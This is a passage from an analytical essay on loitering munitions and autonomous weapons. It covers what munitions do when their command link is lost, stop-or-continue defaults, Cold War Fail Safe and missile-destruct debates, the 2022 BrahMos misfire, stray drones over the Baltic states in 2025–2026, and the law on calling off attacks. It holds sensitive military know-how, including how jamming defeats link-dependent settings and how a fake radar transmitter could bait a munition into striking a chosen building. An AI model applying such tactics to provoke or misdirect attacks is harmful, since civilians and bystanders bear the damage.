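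Training could improve operators' chances, but little is public about how much they receive. Bode and Watts report that Ukrainian operators of the Phoenix Ghost, an American loitering munition, appear to have had a one-week course. For the Switchblade, an American official spoke of "some minimal training" for people who already knew how to fly drones. A short course may be enough to teach someone to launch and steer the munition, but to learn when its software is likely to be wrong, operators need to see it make mistakes, not just watch successful demonstrations. Bode and Watts recommend that states publish details of this training where appropriate.

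## What a munition does when it loses its command link

Once a munition's radio link fails, even a well-trained operator can no longer control it. The munition then follows its lost-link behaviour, which the crew or the designers chose before launch, without knowing when the link would fail or what would be in the munition's path at that moment.

Jamming is the best-known cause of a lost link, but hills and buildings can also block the signal. According to TWZ's *Drone Warfare’s Terrifying AI-Enabled Next Step Is Imminent*, most drones that chase moving targets need a continuous line-of-sight link to their operator, and few can carry satellite equipment instead. If a ridge 100 metres high stands three kilometres from the operator, and the target is ten kilometres from the operator on the far side, the ridge blocks the signal whenever the munition is below about 330 metres over the target.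 In a 30-degree dive at 51 metres a second, the Switchblade 600's advertised speed, the munition drops below that height about 13 seconds before impact. The operator in the earlier example needed nine seconds to save the cyclist, so here the link would be lost before the cyclist appeared.

### The possible behaviours

The simplest setting is for the munition to continue to a target that a person has already approved. The Switchblade can fly itself to a target once a person has designated it, and TWZ notes that this helps when the link drops close to the ground. To prevent the attack, a jammer would have to break the link before the approval. After the link is lost, nobody can call off the attack if the approval was a mistake or a civilian has since arrived.

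A jammer gains even less against a munition set to search and attack alone if it loses its link. But this setting can be much more dangerous, because jamming then turns a supervised weapon into an autonomous one. In the earlier example, an unsupervised munition had an 18% chance of a wrong attack during a two-hour search. An operator who catches nine of every ten mistakes reduces that to about 2% if the link holds. If the link fails after an hour and the munition carries on alone, the chance is about 10%. Defenders who jam such munitions over their own town may therefore be putting its residents at greater risk. The US directive on autonomous weapons has a separate clause on lost communications.

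TWZ suggests that a self-targeting drone that finds no target could return home, self-destruct or attack a fixed secondary target that the crew programmed before launch. The crew's information about that secondary target would keep getting older until the munition arrived.

If a munition is programmed to return to a set point when it loses its link, jamming the link prevents the attack. The army may get the munition back, but an armed aircraft that nobody can contact is then flying towards its own crew. The munition also can't return once its battery is too low for the flight back, so it needs another setting for the rest of its flight.

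A munition in holding mode circles until the link comes back. This suits short breaks, such as when it flies behind a hill, but a defender who keeps jamming can drain the battery. Meanwhile an armed aircraft stays overhead, and the operator's last view of the area becomes more out of date. An operator who regains contact after 20 minutes should have to approve the target again.

Self-destruction helps a jammer more than any other response to link loss, because every broken link destroys a munition. An accidental loss of link does little harm if the munition explodes high over empty ground, but more if the fragments fall on a town or the warhead fails to explode. A munition that destroyed itself immediately would do so whenever a ridge blocked its signal, so designers would have to build in a delay.

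Most of these settings work better in combination. For example, a munition could hold for a minute, then fly to an empty field and dive into it. Approvals could also expire. If an approval lapsed 10 seconds after the last contact, the munition that disappeared behind the ridge 13 seconds before impact would have to turn away, but with a 20-second approval it would strike. An expiry time limits how long the munition can act on the operator's judgement, but like a loiter limit, it has to be chosen before anyone knows the circumstances.

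### Stop or go on

Every lost-link setting makes a munition either abandon the attack because it has received no order to continue, or attack because it has received no order to stop.

Suppose 1,000 munitions set out to attack, 20 of them against wrong targets, and that operators judge every target correctly whenever they have a link:

| | Stop unless told to go on | Go on unless told to stop |
|---|---|---|
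| What a jammer gains | The attack ends | Nobody can abort, but the munition still arrives |
| What a forged command could do | Start an attack | End an attack |
| Result if 5% of links fail | 49 correct attacks wasted, no wrong attacks | No correct attacks wasted, 1 wrong attack |
| Result if 60% of links fail | 588 correct attacks wasted, no wrong attacks | No correct attacks wasted, 12 wrong attacks |

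In both cases, "stop" prevents 49 correct attacks for every wrong one, because there are 49 correct targets for every wrong one. Heavier jamming raises both totals but leaves the ratio unchanged. An army that trusts its munitions will therefore see "stop" as a large loss of correct attacks. That loss is greatest under heavy jamming, when "go on" also lets the most wrong attacks through.

The ratio is very different when most attacks would be mistakes. The US Strategic Air Command, which ran the country's nuclear bombers, was in this position in the late 1950s. A warning of a Soviet attack was far more likely to be false than real, and a single bomber that flew on by mistake could have started a nuclear war.

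The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS* (1958) describes an arrangement called "Fail Safe". Bombers could take off on a warning, but their crews had orders to turn back at a set point on the route unless they had received the "go" word. Time's *The Safety Catch On the Deterrent* adds that the point varied with every mission and that crews had to cross-check an order to proceed. The cross-check mattered because crews turned back by default, so the dangerous forgery was an order to proceed.

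In tests, 95% of the mission aircraft received the "go" word, and the chief of staff expected to get close to 100%. At 95%, about five bombers in every 100 would have gone home in a real war. Under the opposite default, a recall message that got through equally often would have missed about five in every 100 after a false alarm, and those five would have flown on to their targets. The Air Force accepted the wasted bombers. (The tests took place in peacetime. A Soviet attack on American transmitters would presumably have sent more bombers home.)

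The National Security Archive, a research centre that publishes declassified documents, describes a trial in which nuclear-armed B-52s stayed in the air continuously from September to December 1958. The bombers kept to their orbits unless they received a "go-code", an arrangement that became known as positive control.

An armed aircraft waiting for orders can still crash, so the chief of staff overstated the case in claiming that Fail Safe put bombers in the air "without the slightest risk" if the alert was false. B-52s carrying hydrogen bombs crashed in Spain in 1966 and in Greenland in 1968, and both accidents scattered plutonium.

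A bomber that aborted its attack lost little because it could land and fly again the next day. Most loitering munitions cannot be reused, so every needless abort uses one up.

### Missiles that nobody could call back

The same memorandum warned that the United States would not want to launch missiles on a doubtful warning, because it could not turn them back. *The 1970s ICBM ‘Window of Vulnerability’ Still Lingers* (von Hippel, 2024) explains that a Minuteman missile on an Air Force test flight carries explosive charges along each stage of its booster. If it veers off course, a command sets them off and the missile falls into the sea. Nuclear-armed Minutemen have no such device.

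The reason is the fear that an enemy might obtain the command. *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* (Allen and Levin, 2024) quotes General Thomas Power, an early head of Strategic Air Command, by way of the historian Eric Schlosser. Power thought a recall or self-destruct mechanism would let people with inside knowledge "dud" the weapon. An enemy who stole the command could have disabled an American retaliatory strike in flight.

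The physicist Sherman Frankel tried to answer this objection. Frankel (1990), in *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction*, proposed a system that would work in five steps:

1. Satellites, radars or sensors at the silos detect a launch.
2. The report goes to a control centre.
3. Only people with the authority to launch decide whether to destroy the missile.
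4. Satellites relay a coded destruct command.
5. The launching country tells the target country where the missile is, so that it can watch the destruction.

Disarming the warhead by radio would have been simpler and cheaper, but a disarmed missile looks the same on radar as an armed one, and the target country might retaliate before it landed. Frankel worried that a government could stage a conventional explosion that left the warhead intact. He therefore also considered detonating the warhead at very low yield far above the earth, which X-ray detectors could confirm. A nuclear-armed cruise missile could instead turn towards an empty stretch of ocean and climb to where the other side could see it.

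Frankel thought an enemy's chance of guessing the destruct code was well under one in a million, because the missile would accept only a few attempts in a short period. To guard against theft, he proposed storing parts of the codes in separate places, but he conceded that nobody could eliminate the risk of espionage. McGeorge Bundy, who had been President Kennedy's national security adviser, told him that a president would want to hear that there was no risk at all.

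His answer to Bundy was a second command that would permanently switch off the missile's destruct receiver. The receiver would stay on in peacetime and in a crisis, when an accidental launch is the main worry. Once a president had irrevocably decided on war, the control centre could send the disabling command, making a stolen destruct code worthless. An enemy who stole the disabling command would gain very little, since it could only return the missile to the condition every nuclear-armed American missile is in now.

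This seems a good answer for a deliberate war, but it doesn't cover a launch on warning, when a president fires before any enemy warhead has landed. Frankel wanted the receiver left on in that case so that leaders could use the missiles' flight time, about 20 minutes, to find out whether the warning was real. During those minutes a stolen code would still work.

The extra time also creates a risk that a president might "play chicken" with missiles that could be called back. Frankel recorded this objection and replied that 40 years of nuclear history hardly suggested it. That history is weak evidence, because no president in those years had missiles that could be stopped after launch. The other side would also see the missiles coming. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2016), American personnel have only three or four minutes to decide whether a warning of a foreign launch is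 genuine. If Russian crews have about as long, Moscow could order its own launch well before Washington destroyed the missiles it had fired.

For a single accidental launch, the case for Frankel's system is much stronger. The country under the missile wants the destruct command to get through, so it has no reason to jam it, unlike an enemy on a battlefield. There is also far more time to send the command than during a munition's dive. Allen and Levin put the flight of a land-based missile at about 30 minutes, and radio contact is possible for nearly all of it, until hot gas around the re-entering warhead blocks the signal in roughly the last minute.

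Frankel also made a legal argument based on a 1971 agreement with the Soviet Union, in which the United States promised to make every effort to render harmless or destroy a nuclear weapon that it had launched by accident. Frankel searched Air Force and contractors' archives and found no official study of how to do this. Senator Sam Nunn took up the cause, and the Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that he wanted the Pentagon to overrule the armed services' longstanding objections. After leaving the Senate, he still recommended destruct devices for American and Russian missiles, according to Aviation Week's *Cheap Missile Defense*.

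The services' objections went beyond espionage, and retired submarine commanders told Frankel that they disliked adding anything that made a weapon more complex and less reliable. Costlow (2024) argued in *A Challenge to Von Hippel's Essay on ICBMs* that the United States already has many protections against unauthorised launch, including locks, safing pins and "inhibit launch" orders from the control centres. von Hippel (2024) answered in *The Author Responds* that he was concerned about a launch that a president had authorised by mistake. The safeguards Costlow lists all act before launch, so they can't stop a missile that is already in the air.

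Von Hippel, citing Frankel, claims that designers could make the risk of a leaked code "infinitesimal". Allen, a retired Marine general, and Levin, who runs a technology company, also think that modern encryption answers the old objection, and they want an abort system on the Sentinel, the missile due to replace the Minuteman. They may be right, but no American missile in service has carried such a system, so their claims remain untested in service.

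Power's objection is weaker against an abort function on a loitering munition. A forged abort might make an army lose one attack or one group of munitions, whereas a forged destruct command could have deprived the United States of its deterrent. Allen and Levin suggest programming the codes immediately before launch. That would suit a munition with a 40-minute battery, because a code that worked for only one flight would be useless to anyone who stole it afterwards.

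### Guidance that works without a link

The war in Ukraine has given drone makers a strong reason to do without the link. TWZ describes Russia and Ukraine as racing to put AI on cheap attack drones, and notes that an enemy can jam an operator's link, detect it, and trace it to the operator. A drone that picks its own targets doesn't transmit, so it avoids these problems. An army may therefore want its munitions to fly without a link even where nobody is jamming.

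In the more limited version, a person still marks the target, and software then finds it in each new image and steers the munition towards it, continuing if the link fails. According to TWZ, small munitions such as the Switchblade have used this version for years.

The lost link, not the guidance software, removes the operator's ability to abort an attack. But losing the link would usually end a manually flown attack, so onboard guidance changes the default from stopping to continuing. This change may have happened without anyone debating it in those terms.

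Losing the link matters more the further away the operator marks the target. At the Switchblade's speed, a target marked from 500 metres is about ten seconds away, so a lost link prevents only aborts that would have been almost too late anyway. From two kilometres, the flight takes 39 seconds, long enough for a family to walk into view. Better cameras and software let the operator mark the target from further away, which lengthens the part of the flight that nobody can stop if the link is lost.

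The guidance also prevents some accidents. A manually flown drone that loses its link 200 metres from a lorry comes down somewhere with its warhead, perhaps on a nearby house. With guidance, it is more likely to hit the lorry.

Outsiders have verified little of what makers claim for this software. Bode and Watts found references to AI for only two of the 24 munitions in their 2023 catalogue, the Russian Lancet-3 and the Turkish Kargu-2. That count is now too old to show how common the technology is, and a reference in open sources does not prove that the software worked. TWZ forecasts that large numbers of cheap drones will soon choose their own targets, and it reports limited use already.

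Combat videos don't establish how reliably a munition's software completes an attack after the link is lost. A clip of a drone hitting a tank does not show whether a person or a program steered it for the last ten seconds, and armies tend to publish their hits. A useful test would count every attack in which the software took over, including those in which it missed or switched to a different object. Neither army has much reason to publish such a count.

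Replacing the radio with an optical fibre that unwinds behind the drone could preserve some ability to stop an attack. Radio jamming does not affect the fibre, so the operator can still see the video feed and abort the attack for as far as the cable reaches.

The other option, which needs no link, is to have the munition break off the attack by itself. According to TWZ, some cruise missiles compare what their sensors detect with a stored image of the target and abort if the match is too poor. The user of a self-targeting drone could similarly set how certain the software must be before it attacks. TWZ expects an army in a desperate war to set that level low and an army under pressure to protect civilians to set it high.

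Requiring a strict match might save a farmer whose lorry only looks like a military one. It does not protect a cyclist beside a real military lorry, because that lorry still matches. Designers could add a rule that the munition breaks off whenever it detects a person close to the target. But soldiers drive military vehicles and stand around them, so unless the software could tell soldiers from civilians, the rule would cancel a large share of lawful attacks, and an army could switch it off.

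## How far the limits contain a provoked or misdirected attack

Even if every timer, battery and radio link works, a munition can hit the wrong target before a limit takes effect. The expected harm depends on how likely a wrong attack is, how much direct damage it does, and how much harm the other side's response causes.

expected harm = chance of a wrong attack × (direct damage + expected harm from the response)

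Retaliation for a mistaken attack can easily do more harm than the attack itself. In an invented example, a munition hits a radar by mistake and kills its crew of five. If there is a 1% chance that the radar's owner retaliates and starts a war that kills 10,000 people, the response adds 100 expected deaths to the five. A warhead half as powerful might save two or three of the crew, while a convincing explanation that halved the chance of war would prevent 50 expected deaths.

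Time limits lower the chance of a wrong attack. Warhead size and the number of munitions launched determine the direct damage it causes, and no device on a munition directly controls how the attacked side responds.

| Limit | Chance of a wrong attack | Direct damage | The other side's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loiter limit | Lower for errors; hardly changed if a provoker acts early | Fewer repeat attacks by other munitions | No direct effect, but the launching state can say when the danger ends |
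| Self-destruction | No attacks after the deadline | Fragments instead of a live warhead | The explosion may itself cause an incident |
| Abort or recall | Lower if someone notices in time | Fewer hits from a salvo | The other side may already have seen the munitions coming |
| Engagement cap | Unchanged for the first attack | A fixed maximum | Fewer attacks to explain |

### Damage before a person can intervene

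In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), Paul Scharre, then at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, defines a weapon's "damage potential" as the damage it could do if it fails, before a human operator can correct it. That depends on the warhead, the type of target, the speed of the attacks, the ammunition on board, the area the weapon can reach, and the delay before someone can act.

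Scharre compares four weapons that hunt radars, two of them hypothetical. All four could have the same seeker and the same fault, which makes them mistake friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars:

| Weapon | Who chooses the target | What the fault could do |
|---|---|---|
| HARM missile | A person, before launch | One wrong attack, if the wrong object is in view during a flight of about four and a half minutes |
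| Harpy | The munition | One wrong attack anywhere in a wide area, over two and a half hours or more |
| Drone that asks for approval | A person, for each target | One stray missile before the operator stops approving attacks |
| Drone that attacks alone | The drone | Wrong attacks until it runs out of missiles, possibly over 8 to 24 hours |

A person can stop launching Harpies after the first mistake but may be unable to recall those already in the air. Twenty Harpies with the same fault can therefore do about as much damage as one drone carrying 20 missiles. Scharre asks armies to add up the potential damage from all weapons of one type operating at once. He argues that soldiers also make mistakes, but that thousands of them are extremely unlikely to make the same one in the same way.

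People do not always prevent the first wrong attack. Patriot crews shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, but they could then halt the system before it shot down more. Scharre also quotes an account from Kosovo in 1999 in which a person prevented a wrong attack. An American crew was steering a missile towards a suspected Serbian radar when, 12 seconds before impact, the picture showed what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the weapons officer steered the missile into an empty field.

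Even a low error rate can produce many mistaken attacks if encounters are frequent. If a weapon mistakenly attacks a friendly aircraft once in 10,000 encounters, a million encounters will produce about 100 mistakes. Scharre notes that the Pentagon's Defense Science Board put the Patriot's possible encounters with friendly aircraft in the millions.

Scharre's measure, damage potential, covers only damage by the weapon itself. He warns repeatedly that an unintended attack could escalate a crisis, but the measure does not include the likelihood of escalation. A munition with a small warhead can have low damage potential and still hit a building whose owner will retaliate.

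### A radar-hunting munition meets bait

A munition like the Harpy searches for air-defence radars. Someone who wants it to hit a particular building could park a lorry beside that building with a transmitter that imitates an enemy radar. Scharre calls this sort of trick "behavioral hacking" because it exploits a weapon's predictable behaviour and requires no access to its computer.

If the munition finds the bait after ten minutes, cutting its loiter limit from two hours to thirty minutes does not prevent the attack. Only a limit shorter than ten minutes would. In the earlier search example, the same cut lowered the chance of an accidental wrong attack from about 18% to about 5%, because errors can occur at any point in the search. A provoker, however, chooses a moment when the munition is active, and thirty minutes is usually long enough to do that.

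A shorter limit does help when the provoker needs time to prepare or does not know when munitions are overhead. If it takes 45 minutes to drive the lorry into position after the munition appears, the thirty-minute munition will have expired. A provoker who does not know when munitions are overhead may only dare to transmit briefly. If the army launches four munitions a day at unpredictable times, one is overhead for eight hours a day with the two-hour limit and for two hours with the thirty-minute limit. A single short transmission at a random moment then has a 33% chance of coinciding with a munition under the two-hour limit and an 8% chance under the thirty-minute limit. But a provoker who can leave the transmitter running all day will succeed with either limit.

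Direct damage is limited to one warhead per munition. The first hit will probably destroy the transmitter, leaving the other munitions with nothing to home in on, but five transmitters could attract five munitions. Operators cannot give new approval to a munition with no data link, so in practice the engagement cap is the number of munitions the army launches.

If the building belongs to a neutral country, that country will find fragments of the army's munition in the ruins, which may be just what the provoker wanted. The loiter limit has no effect on how that country responds. Making the decoy harder to build would be more useful. If the munition also had to detect a radar with its camera, the provoker would need a convincing dummy as well as a signal.

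### A salvo launched on a false alarm

In this case, a defensive system detects what appear to be incoming rockets and automatically launches munitions at the place they seem to have come from, although nobody is trying to provoke an attack.

Nuclear warning systems have produced false alarms of this kind. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that the United States would not start a nuclear war with only five, and reported a malfunction. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds. Scharre also describes two American false alarms. In 1979 a training tape left in a computer at NORAD, the American air-defence command, led officers to believe an attack was under way until early-warning radars showed otherwise. In 1980 a faulty chip produced a warning of 2,200 Soviet missiles, and the national security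 adviser was about to inform the president when NORAD realised the mistake.

In all three cases, people had to decide whether to launch in response to the warning. Scharre writes that an autonomous system in Petrov's place would have done "whatever it was programmed to do."

If the supposed firing point is 40 km away and the munitions fly at 185 km/h, they arrive after about 13 minutes, within either a two-hour or a thirty-minute limit. If a real enemy battery is there, the munitions attack it within minutes, and the army has hit a legitimate kind of target before any war had started. If the place is empty, the munitions begin to search, and the shorter limit prevents most of the errors they might make.

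Slowing the launch does more to limit the damage. If the system launches one munition every five seconds and an officer takes a minute to recognise the false alarm, about 12 are already in the air. An interval of 30 seconds reduces that to about two, and an engagement cap of four limits it to four. The officer then has about 12 minutes to send one abort command to the whole group, if the link works. But by then the other side may have seen the munitions on radar and launched its own.

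If the other side's response is also automatic, the exchange can escalate faster than either government can intervene. Scharre compares this with the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones share index lost nearly 10% within minutes. An automated sale and high-frequency trading programs at least made the fall worse, although researchers still dispute its causes. Regulators responded with "circuit breakers" that stop trading when prices drop too fast, and more than 1,000 of them tripped on one day in August 2015. Scharre points out that in war "there is no arbiter to call 'time out'".

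The Arms Control Association's *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* goes further, arguing that nobody could truly foresee or test how two adversaries' swarms would interact, and that an uncontrolled slide from crisis to war is possible. *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, an article published by the US Air Force's Air University, applies research on international crises to these weapons and notes that politicians and commanders may have different understandings of what the weapons can do. A minister could promise the other side that the attacks will stop, without knowing that the weapons can't be stopped.

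Neither the market crash nor the arguments about swarms show how likely such an exchange is. A simple model does show what it would depend on. If each attack triggers r further attacks on average, the total is

1 + r + r² + r³ + …

If r is 0.5, one mistaken attack leads to two attacks in total, and if r is 0.9, it leads to ten. If r is 1 or more, the attacks continue until someone intervenes or the munitions run out.

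If r is 1.5 and each round takes five minutes, there will be about 32 attacks in the first half-hour. Switching off automatic responses after thirty minutes would therefore come too late to prevent most of the harm, though it would be far better than waiting two hours. If each side capped itself at four attacks, there would be at most eight. Of the limits an army can impose without the enemy's agreement, an engagement cap is the closest to a circuit breaker, and it stops the chain even if only one side adopts it.

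### A minefield that outlasts a ceasefire

A shorter limit works much better here. An army scatters 1,000 mines, and ten days later the two sides agree a ceasefire. The table gives the remaining danger in mine-days, the measure used earlier for the CCW's limits, and assumes that every mine whose timer fails stays live until its battery runs out 120 days after laying:

| Self-destruct time | Live mine-days after the ceasefire, if 10% of timers fail | If 1% of timers fail |
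|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 29,000 | 20,900 |
| 15 days | 15,500 | 6,050 |
| 48 hours | 11,000 | 1,100 |

Cutting the timer from 30 days to 48 hours reduces the remaining danger by a little over 60% if one timer in ten fails, and by about 95% if one in a hundred does. When the failure rate is high, most of the danger left after a short timer comes from munitions whose timers failed.

The timer also helps against a provoker in this case. Someone who wants to wreck the ceasefire could drive cattle or lead villagers into the minefield, but the explosion would have to come after the ceasefire begins. If all the mines have expired by then, the provoker cannot set one off. In the bait case, an attack at any time would serve the provoker's purpose.

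Loitering munitions can cause the same problem for a shorter time. A Harpy with nine hours of endurance, launched an hour before a ceasefire, could attack a radar almost eight hours after the ceasefire began. In a footnote, Scharre credits John Borrie of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research with pointing out that a weapon that no longer obeys commands could cause "accidental mining". Troops would have to avoid the whole area in which it might strike, even if it never attacked anything. With a thirty-minute limit, they would have to avoid the area for no more than thirty minutes.

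A single mine explosion does limited damage, but the other side may treat it as a breach of the ceasefire. An army can reduce that risk by declaring in the ceasefire agreement where its mines are and when the last one expires. The declaration makes an explosion before that date easier to accept, but a later one becomes harder to accept, even though the cause may be a failed timer rather than a new mine.

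### The case for limits after a wrong attack

Limits can indirectly affect how the other side responds. After a munition hits the wrong target, the launching state can tell the other side that everything it has in the air will expire by a stated time, and the other side can check this by watching the sky. If the munitions can loiter for nine hours, the other side would have to wait through up to nine hours of possible attacks before deciding whether to believe that the strike was a mistake.

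A short limit also reduces repeat attacks. In the earlier search example, a munition made about 0.1 wrong attacks per hour on average. If 20 of them take off together and one hits the wrong thing after ten minutes, the other 19 will make on average about 0.6 further wrong attacks with a thirty-minute limit and about 3.2 with a two-hour limit, assuming nobody can abort them. A single wrong attack looks much more like an accident than four in two hours.

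The effect on credibility depends on how the other side interprets a limit that fails. The best-documented case involves a cruise missile with no warhead.

### The Indian missile in Pakistan

On 9 March 2022 India fired a BrahMos supersonic cruise missile into Pakistan. The BrahMos flies to coordinates and does not select its own targets, so it is not an autonomous munition, but the case shows how a nuclear-armed neighbour reacted to a launch that India says was accidental.

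According to The Wire's *India needs to come clean on accidental firing of missile*, Pakistan's air force tracked the missile for almost all of its flight, which lasted less than seven minutes. The missile flew south-west over India, then turned north-west and crossed the border. It came down at Mian Channu, about 124 km inside Pakistan, where it destroyed a wall and hurt nobody.

The missile spent more than half of its flight over Pakistan. That left about three minutes to destroy it over India, and less than that after it turned.

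Reports conflict on whether the BrahMos missile that India accidentally fired into Pakistan could have been stopped after launch. Analysts told The Wire that the BrahMos could self-destruct or take new instructions in flight, and they wondered why its crew had used neither option. BusinessWorld's *Commanding officer, others to blame for accidentally firing BrahMos missile into Pakistan* says the launch could not be aborted because the missile had no self-destruct mechanism, but it relies on reports that the Indian Air Force had not confirmed. Dawn's *Why did India fail to immediately inform about accidental missile launch* reports that Pakistan's Foreign Office publicly asked India whether the missile had such a mechanism and, if so, why it had failed.

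India acknowledged the launch two days later. It called the incident "deeply regrettable" and blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance, according to DW's *India reports 'accidental firing' of missile into Pakistan* (2022). A retired Indian air marshal believed India had warned Pakistan earlier over a military hotline, but The Wire could not confirm this.

India's explanation then changed. In August an inquiry attributed the launch to human error and the air force dismissed three officers, Kadidal (2022) reported for Janes. The air force later said in a court filing that a convoy commander had not made sure that crews disconnected the missiles' combat connectors before a road journey, according to *IAF reveals reasons behind accidental BrahMos combat missile firing into Pakistan* on The Defence Space, a small trade site.

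These details did not convince everyone in Pakistan. Kazmi, writing for a Pakistani research institute, argues that they show the launch was either careless or deliberate, not pure chance. *Real motives behind BrahMos firing into Pakistan*, an opinion article in The Express Tribune, argues that if the launch had been an accident, India would have steered the missile away from Pakistan, or destroyed it over Indian territory if it had a self-destruct mode. It concludes that India was testing Pakistan's reaction.

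A calculation makes the logic of that argument clearer. Suppose Pakistan initially thinks an accident and a deliberate launch equally likely. If it knows the missile has no self-destruct device, the missile's arrival does not change those odds. If it believes India can destroy 90% of accidental launches in time, it would expect only one in ten accidental launches to arrive, but every deliberate one. When a missile arrives, the chance that it is an accident therefore falls from 50% to about 9%.

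A well-known self-destruct device therefore prevents most accidents and makes the remaining ones harder to explain. It is still worth having if it works, because nine out of ten accidental missiles never reach the other country. But if a state exaggerates the device's reliability, more missiles get through than it claimed, and the other country is still likely to suspect that they were launched deliberately.

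Kimball's (2022) *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan* notes that Pakistan did not fire back. It summoned India's chargé d'affaires, demanded a joint investigation, and warned that, with such short distances and response times, a misinterpretation could lead to self-defence measures with "grave consequences". The Indian government's lawyer later told the Delhi High Court that the launch "could have led to a situation of war", according to The Wire's *Misfired BrahMos Which Landed in Pakistan Could Have Led to Warlike Situation*.

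The weapon carried no warhead, so the only direct damage was to a wall. Pakistan showed restraint and responded only with protests. No built-in time limit seems to have played any part in containing the incident.

### Drones that strayed in 2025 and 2026

The war in Ukraine has produced many more cases, though mostly with drones that fly to locations chosen in advance. In September 2025, NATO jets shot down drones over Poland for the first time, according to Kyiv Independent's *Estonia, Romania report drone incursions amid Russian and Ukrainian aerial attacks*. In March 2026, Ukrainian drones on their way to Russian ports came down in all three Baltic states within about 48 hours. Military Times' *Ukrainian drones hit all three Baltic States* (2026) reports that one hit the chimney of Estonia's Auvere power station and another exploded in Latvia. No one was hurt at Auvere, and the plant kept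 running.

Officials and analysts blamed Russian jamming and false satellite signals. It is much less clear whether Russia steers the drones into NATO countries on purpose. Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine's strikes inside Russia became a headache for its NATO allies* (2026) reports that a spokesperson for Ukraine's foreign ministry says it does. Jaak Tarien, a former commander of Estonia's air force, thinks the drones more likely wander after Russia disrupts them. In *Former Air Force chief*, from Estonia's public broadcaster ERR, he guesses that Russia misleads fewer than 10% of them. Investigators cannot easily tell from wreckage whether a drone was steered or wandered.

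A timer strict enough to protect the Auvere power station would also have destroyed many drones that were merely late. The station is less than 50 km from the port of Ust-Luga, which Ukraine was attacking that night. A drone flying at an assumed 180 km/h covers 50 km in about 17 minutes, so the timer would have had to expire within 17 minutes of the planned strike. But some of Ukraine's targets were up to 1,000 km from its territory, about five and a half hours' flight at that speed, and a headwind that slowed a drone by 5% over that distance would also delay it by about 17 minutes. A timer is more useful against a drone that wanders for hours. A rule that destroys the drone when it leaves a permitted area would fit the problem better, but a drone receiving false satellite signals may miscalculate its position.

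The response in these cases can also far exceed the damage. In May 2026 a drone crashed near an oil depot in the Latvian city of Rēzekne. The crash exposed existing tensions in the governing coalition, and Prime Minister Evika Siliņa announced her resignation on 14 May. Days later Russia's foreign intelligence service claimed, without evidence, that Ukraine was using Latvian territory for attacks, and said the locations of Latvia's "decision-making centers" were well known.

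Even so, the Baltic governments have generally treated the Ukrainian drones as accidents. Estonia's defence minister, Martin Herem, explained why in ERR's *Over 30 Ukrainian drones breached Estonia's airspace in 2026* (2026). Ukraine had sent thousands of drones at targets near Estonia, but only 39 had entered Estonian airspace, most for a few minutes, and six had come down in the country. The low rate and short intrusions made the claim of accident more believable. But Estonia is one of Ukraine's firmest supporters, and a hostile neighbour might have drawn a different conclusion from the same 39 drones.

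Governments are much more suspicious when the weapon may be Russian. Bloomberg's *Nato jets shoot down drone that entered Lithuanian airspace from Belarus* (2026) reports that after NATO jets shot down a drone over Lithuania in September 2026, the defence minister said its flight path would show whether it was a Russian drone, "potentially a provocation", or another country's defensive drone. London Loves Business' *Russian drones trigger alerts across NATO airspace scrambling fighter jets* reports that Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, has warned that Moscow could attack NATO territory and present the attack as an accident. That excuse becomes easier to use if genuine accidents are common.

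The incidents continued into late 2026. *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes* (Sytas and Golubkova, 2026) reports that at least four drones strayed into the Baltic states overnight before 11 November, and that people there received alerts to take shelter. *NATO Council Meets on Russian Missiles That Hit Poland* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that a Russian Kh-101 cruise missile and two other objects came down in eastern Poland on 20 November. A Swedish pilot had permission to shoot down the suspected missile but held fire because bad weather kept him from confirming the target. The objects injured nobody, but NATO's governing council scheduled a meeting about them. *Russian drone flies into Poland during overnight strikes on Ukraine, Warsaw says* (ABC News, 2026) reports another intrusion three days later.

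### What an opponent can do with a known limit

An army could keep a radar crew from waiting out a known limit by varying the limit and announcing only the maximum. If each munition's limit is a random time between 20 and 60 minutes, a crew that switches its radar back on 31 minutes after a munition's launch faces a 72% chance that the munition is still searching. The launching state can still truthfully tell the other side that no munition will stay in the air more than an hour after launch.

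A published expiry date also makes it easier to frame an army. If everyone knows that an army's mines expired on 14 June, someone who lays a captured mine on 20 June can make it look as if the army lied. To rebut the accusation, the army needs records of where it laid its mines and, ideally, their serial numbers.

An army that launches a new thirty-minute munition every thirty minutes keeps one in the air all day, so a provoker has all day to bait one into attacking. The promise that the danger will end by half past two is also worthless if another munition takes off at twenty past. To be useful in a crisis, the deadline has to apply to the whole operation, with no new launches after a wrong attack until a senior commander has looked into it. This is more restrictive than a timer on each munition, because the army gives up the attacks it wanted to make with later munitions.

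Self-destruction over another country is itself an incident. If India had destroyed the BrahMos missile after it crossed the border, debris would have fallen on Pakistan from an altitude of about 12 km, through airspace where Pakistan was already complaining of danger to civilian flights. Moldova temporarily closed its northern airspace in September 2026 after Russian drones entered it and at least one exploded.

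A munition that becomes inert avoids the explosion but leaves its warhead behind. Romanian specialists had to blow up a drone of unknown origin that a resident found in a field on 1 September 2026. However, intact wreckage can contain evidence of the planned route. Herem said the parts recovered in Estonia had not disproved Ukraine's account. A drone that destroys itself leaves investigators less evidence for deciding whether its flight was an accident.

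## What law and policy require of autonomous weapons

No treaty sets a maximum flight time for loitering munitions or requires their makers to fit an abort function. These weapons are subject to the general law on attacks and to national policies such as the US directive on autonomous weapons. In September 2026, states also agreed on non-binding draft rules in Geneva.

### The duty to call off an attack

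Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that civilians would suffer excessive harm. It also requires constant care to spare civilians. The United States and Türkiye have not joined the protocol, though the United States accepts that international humanitarian law (IHL, the law that governs fighting) requires precautions in attack.

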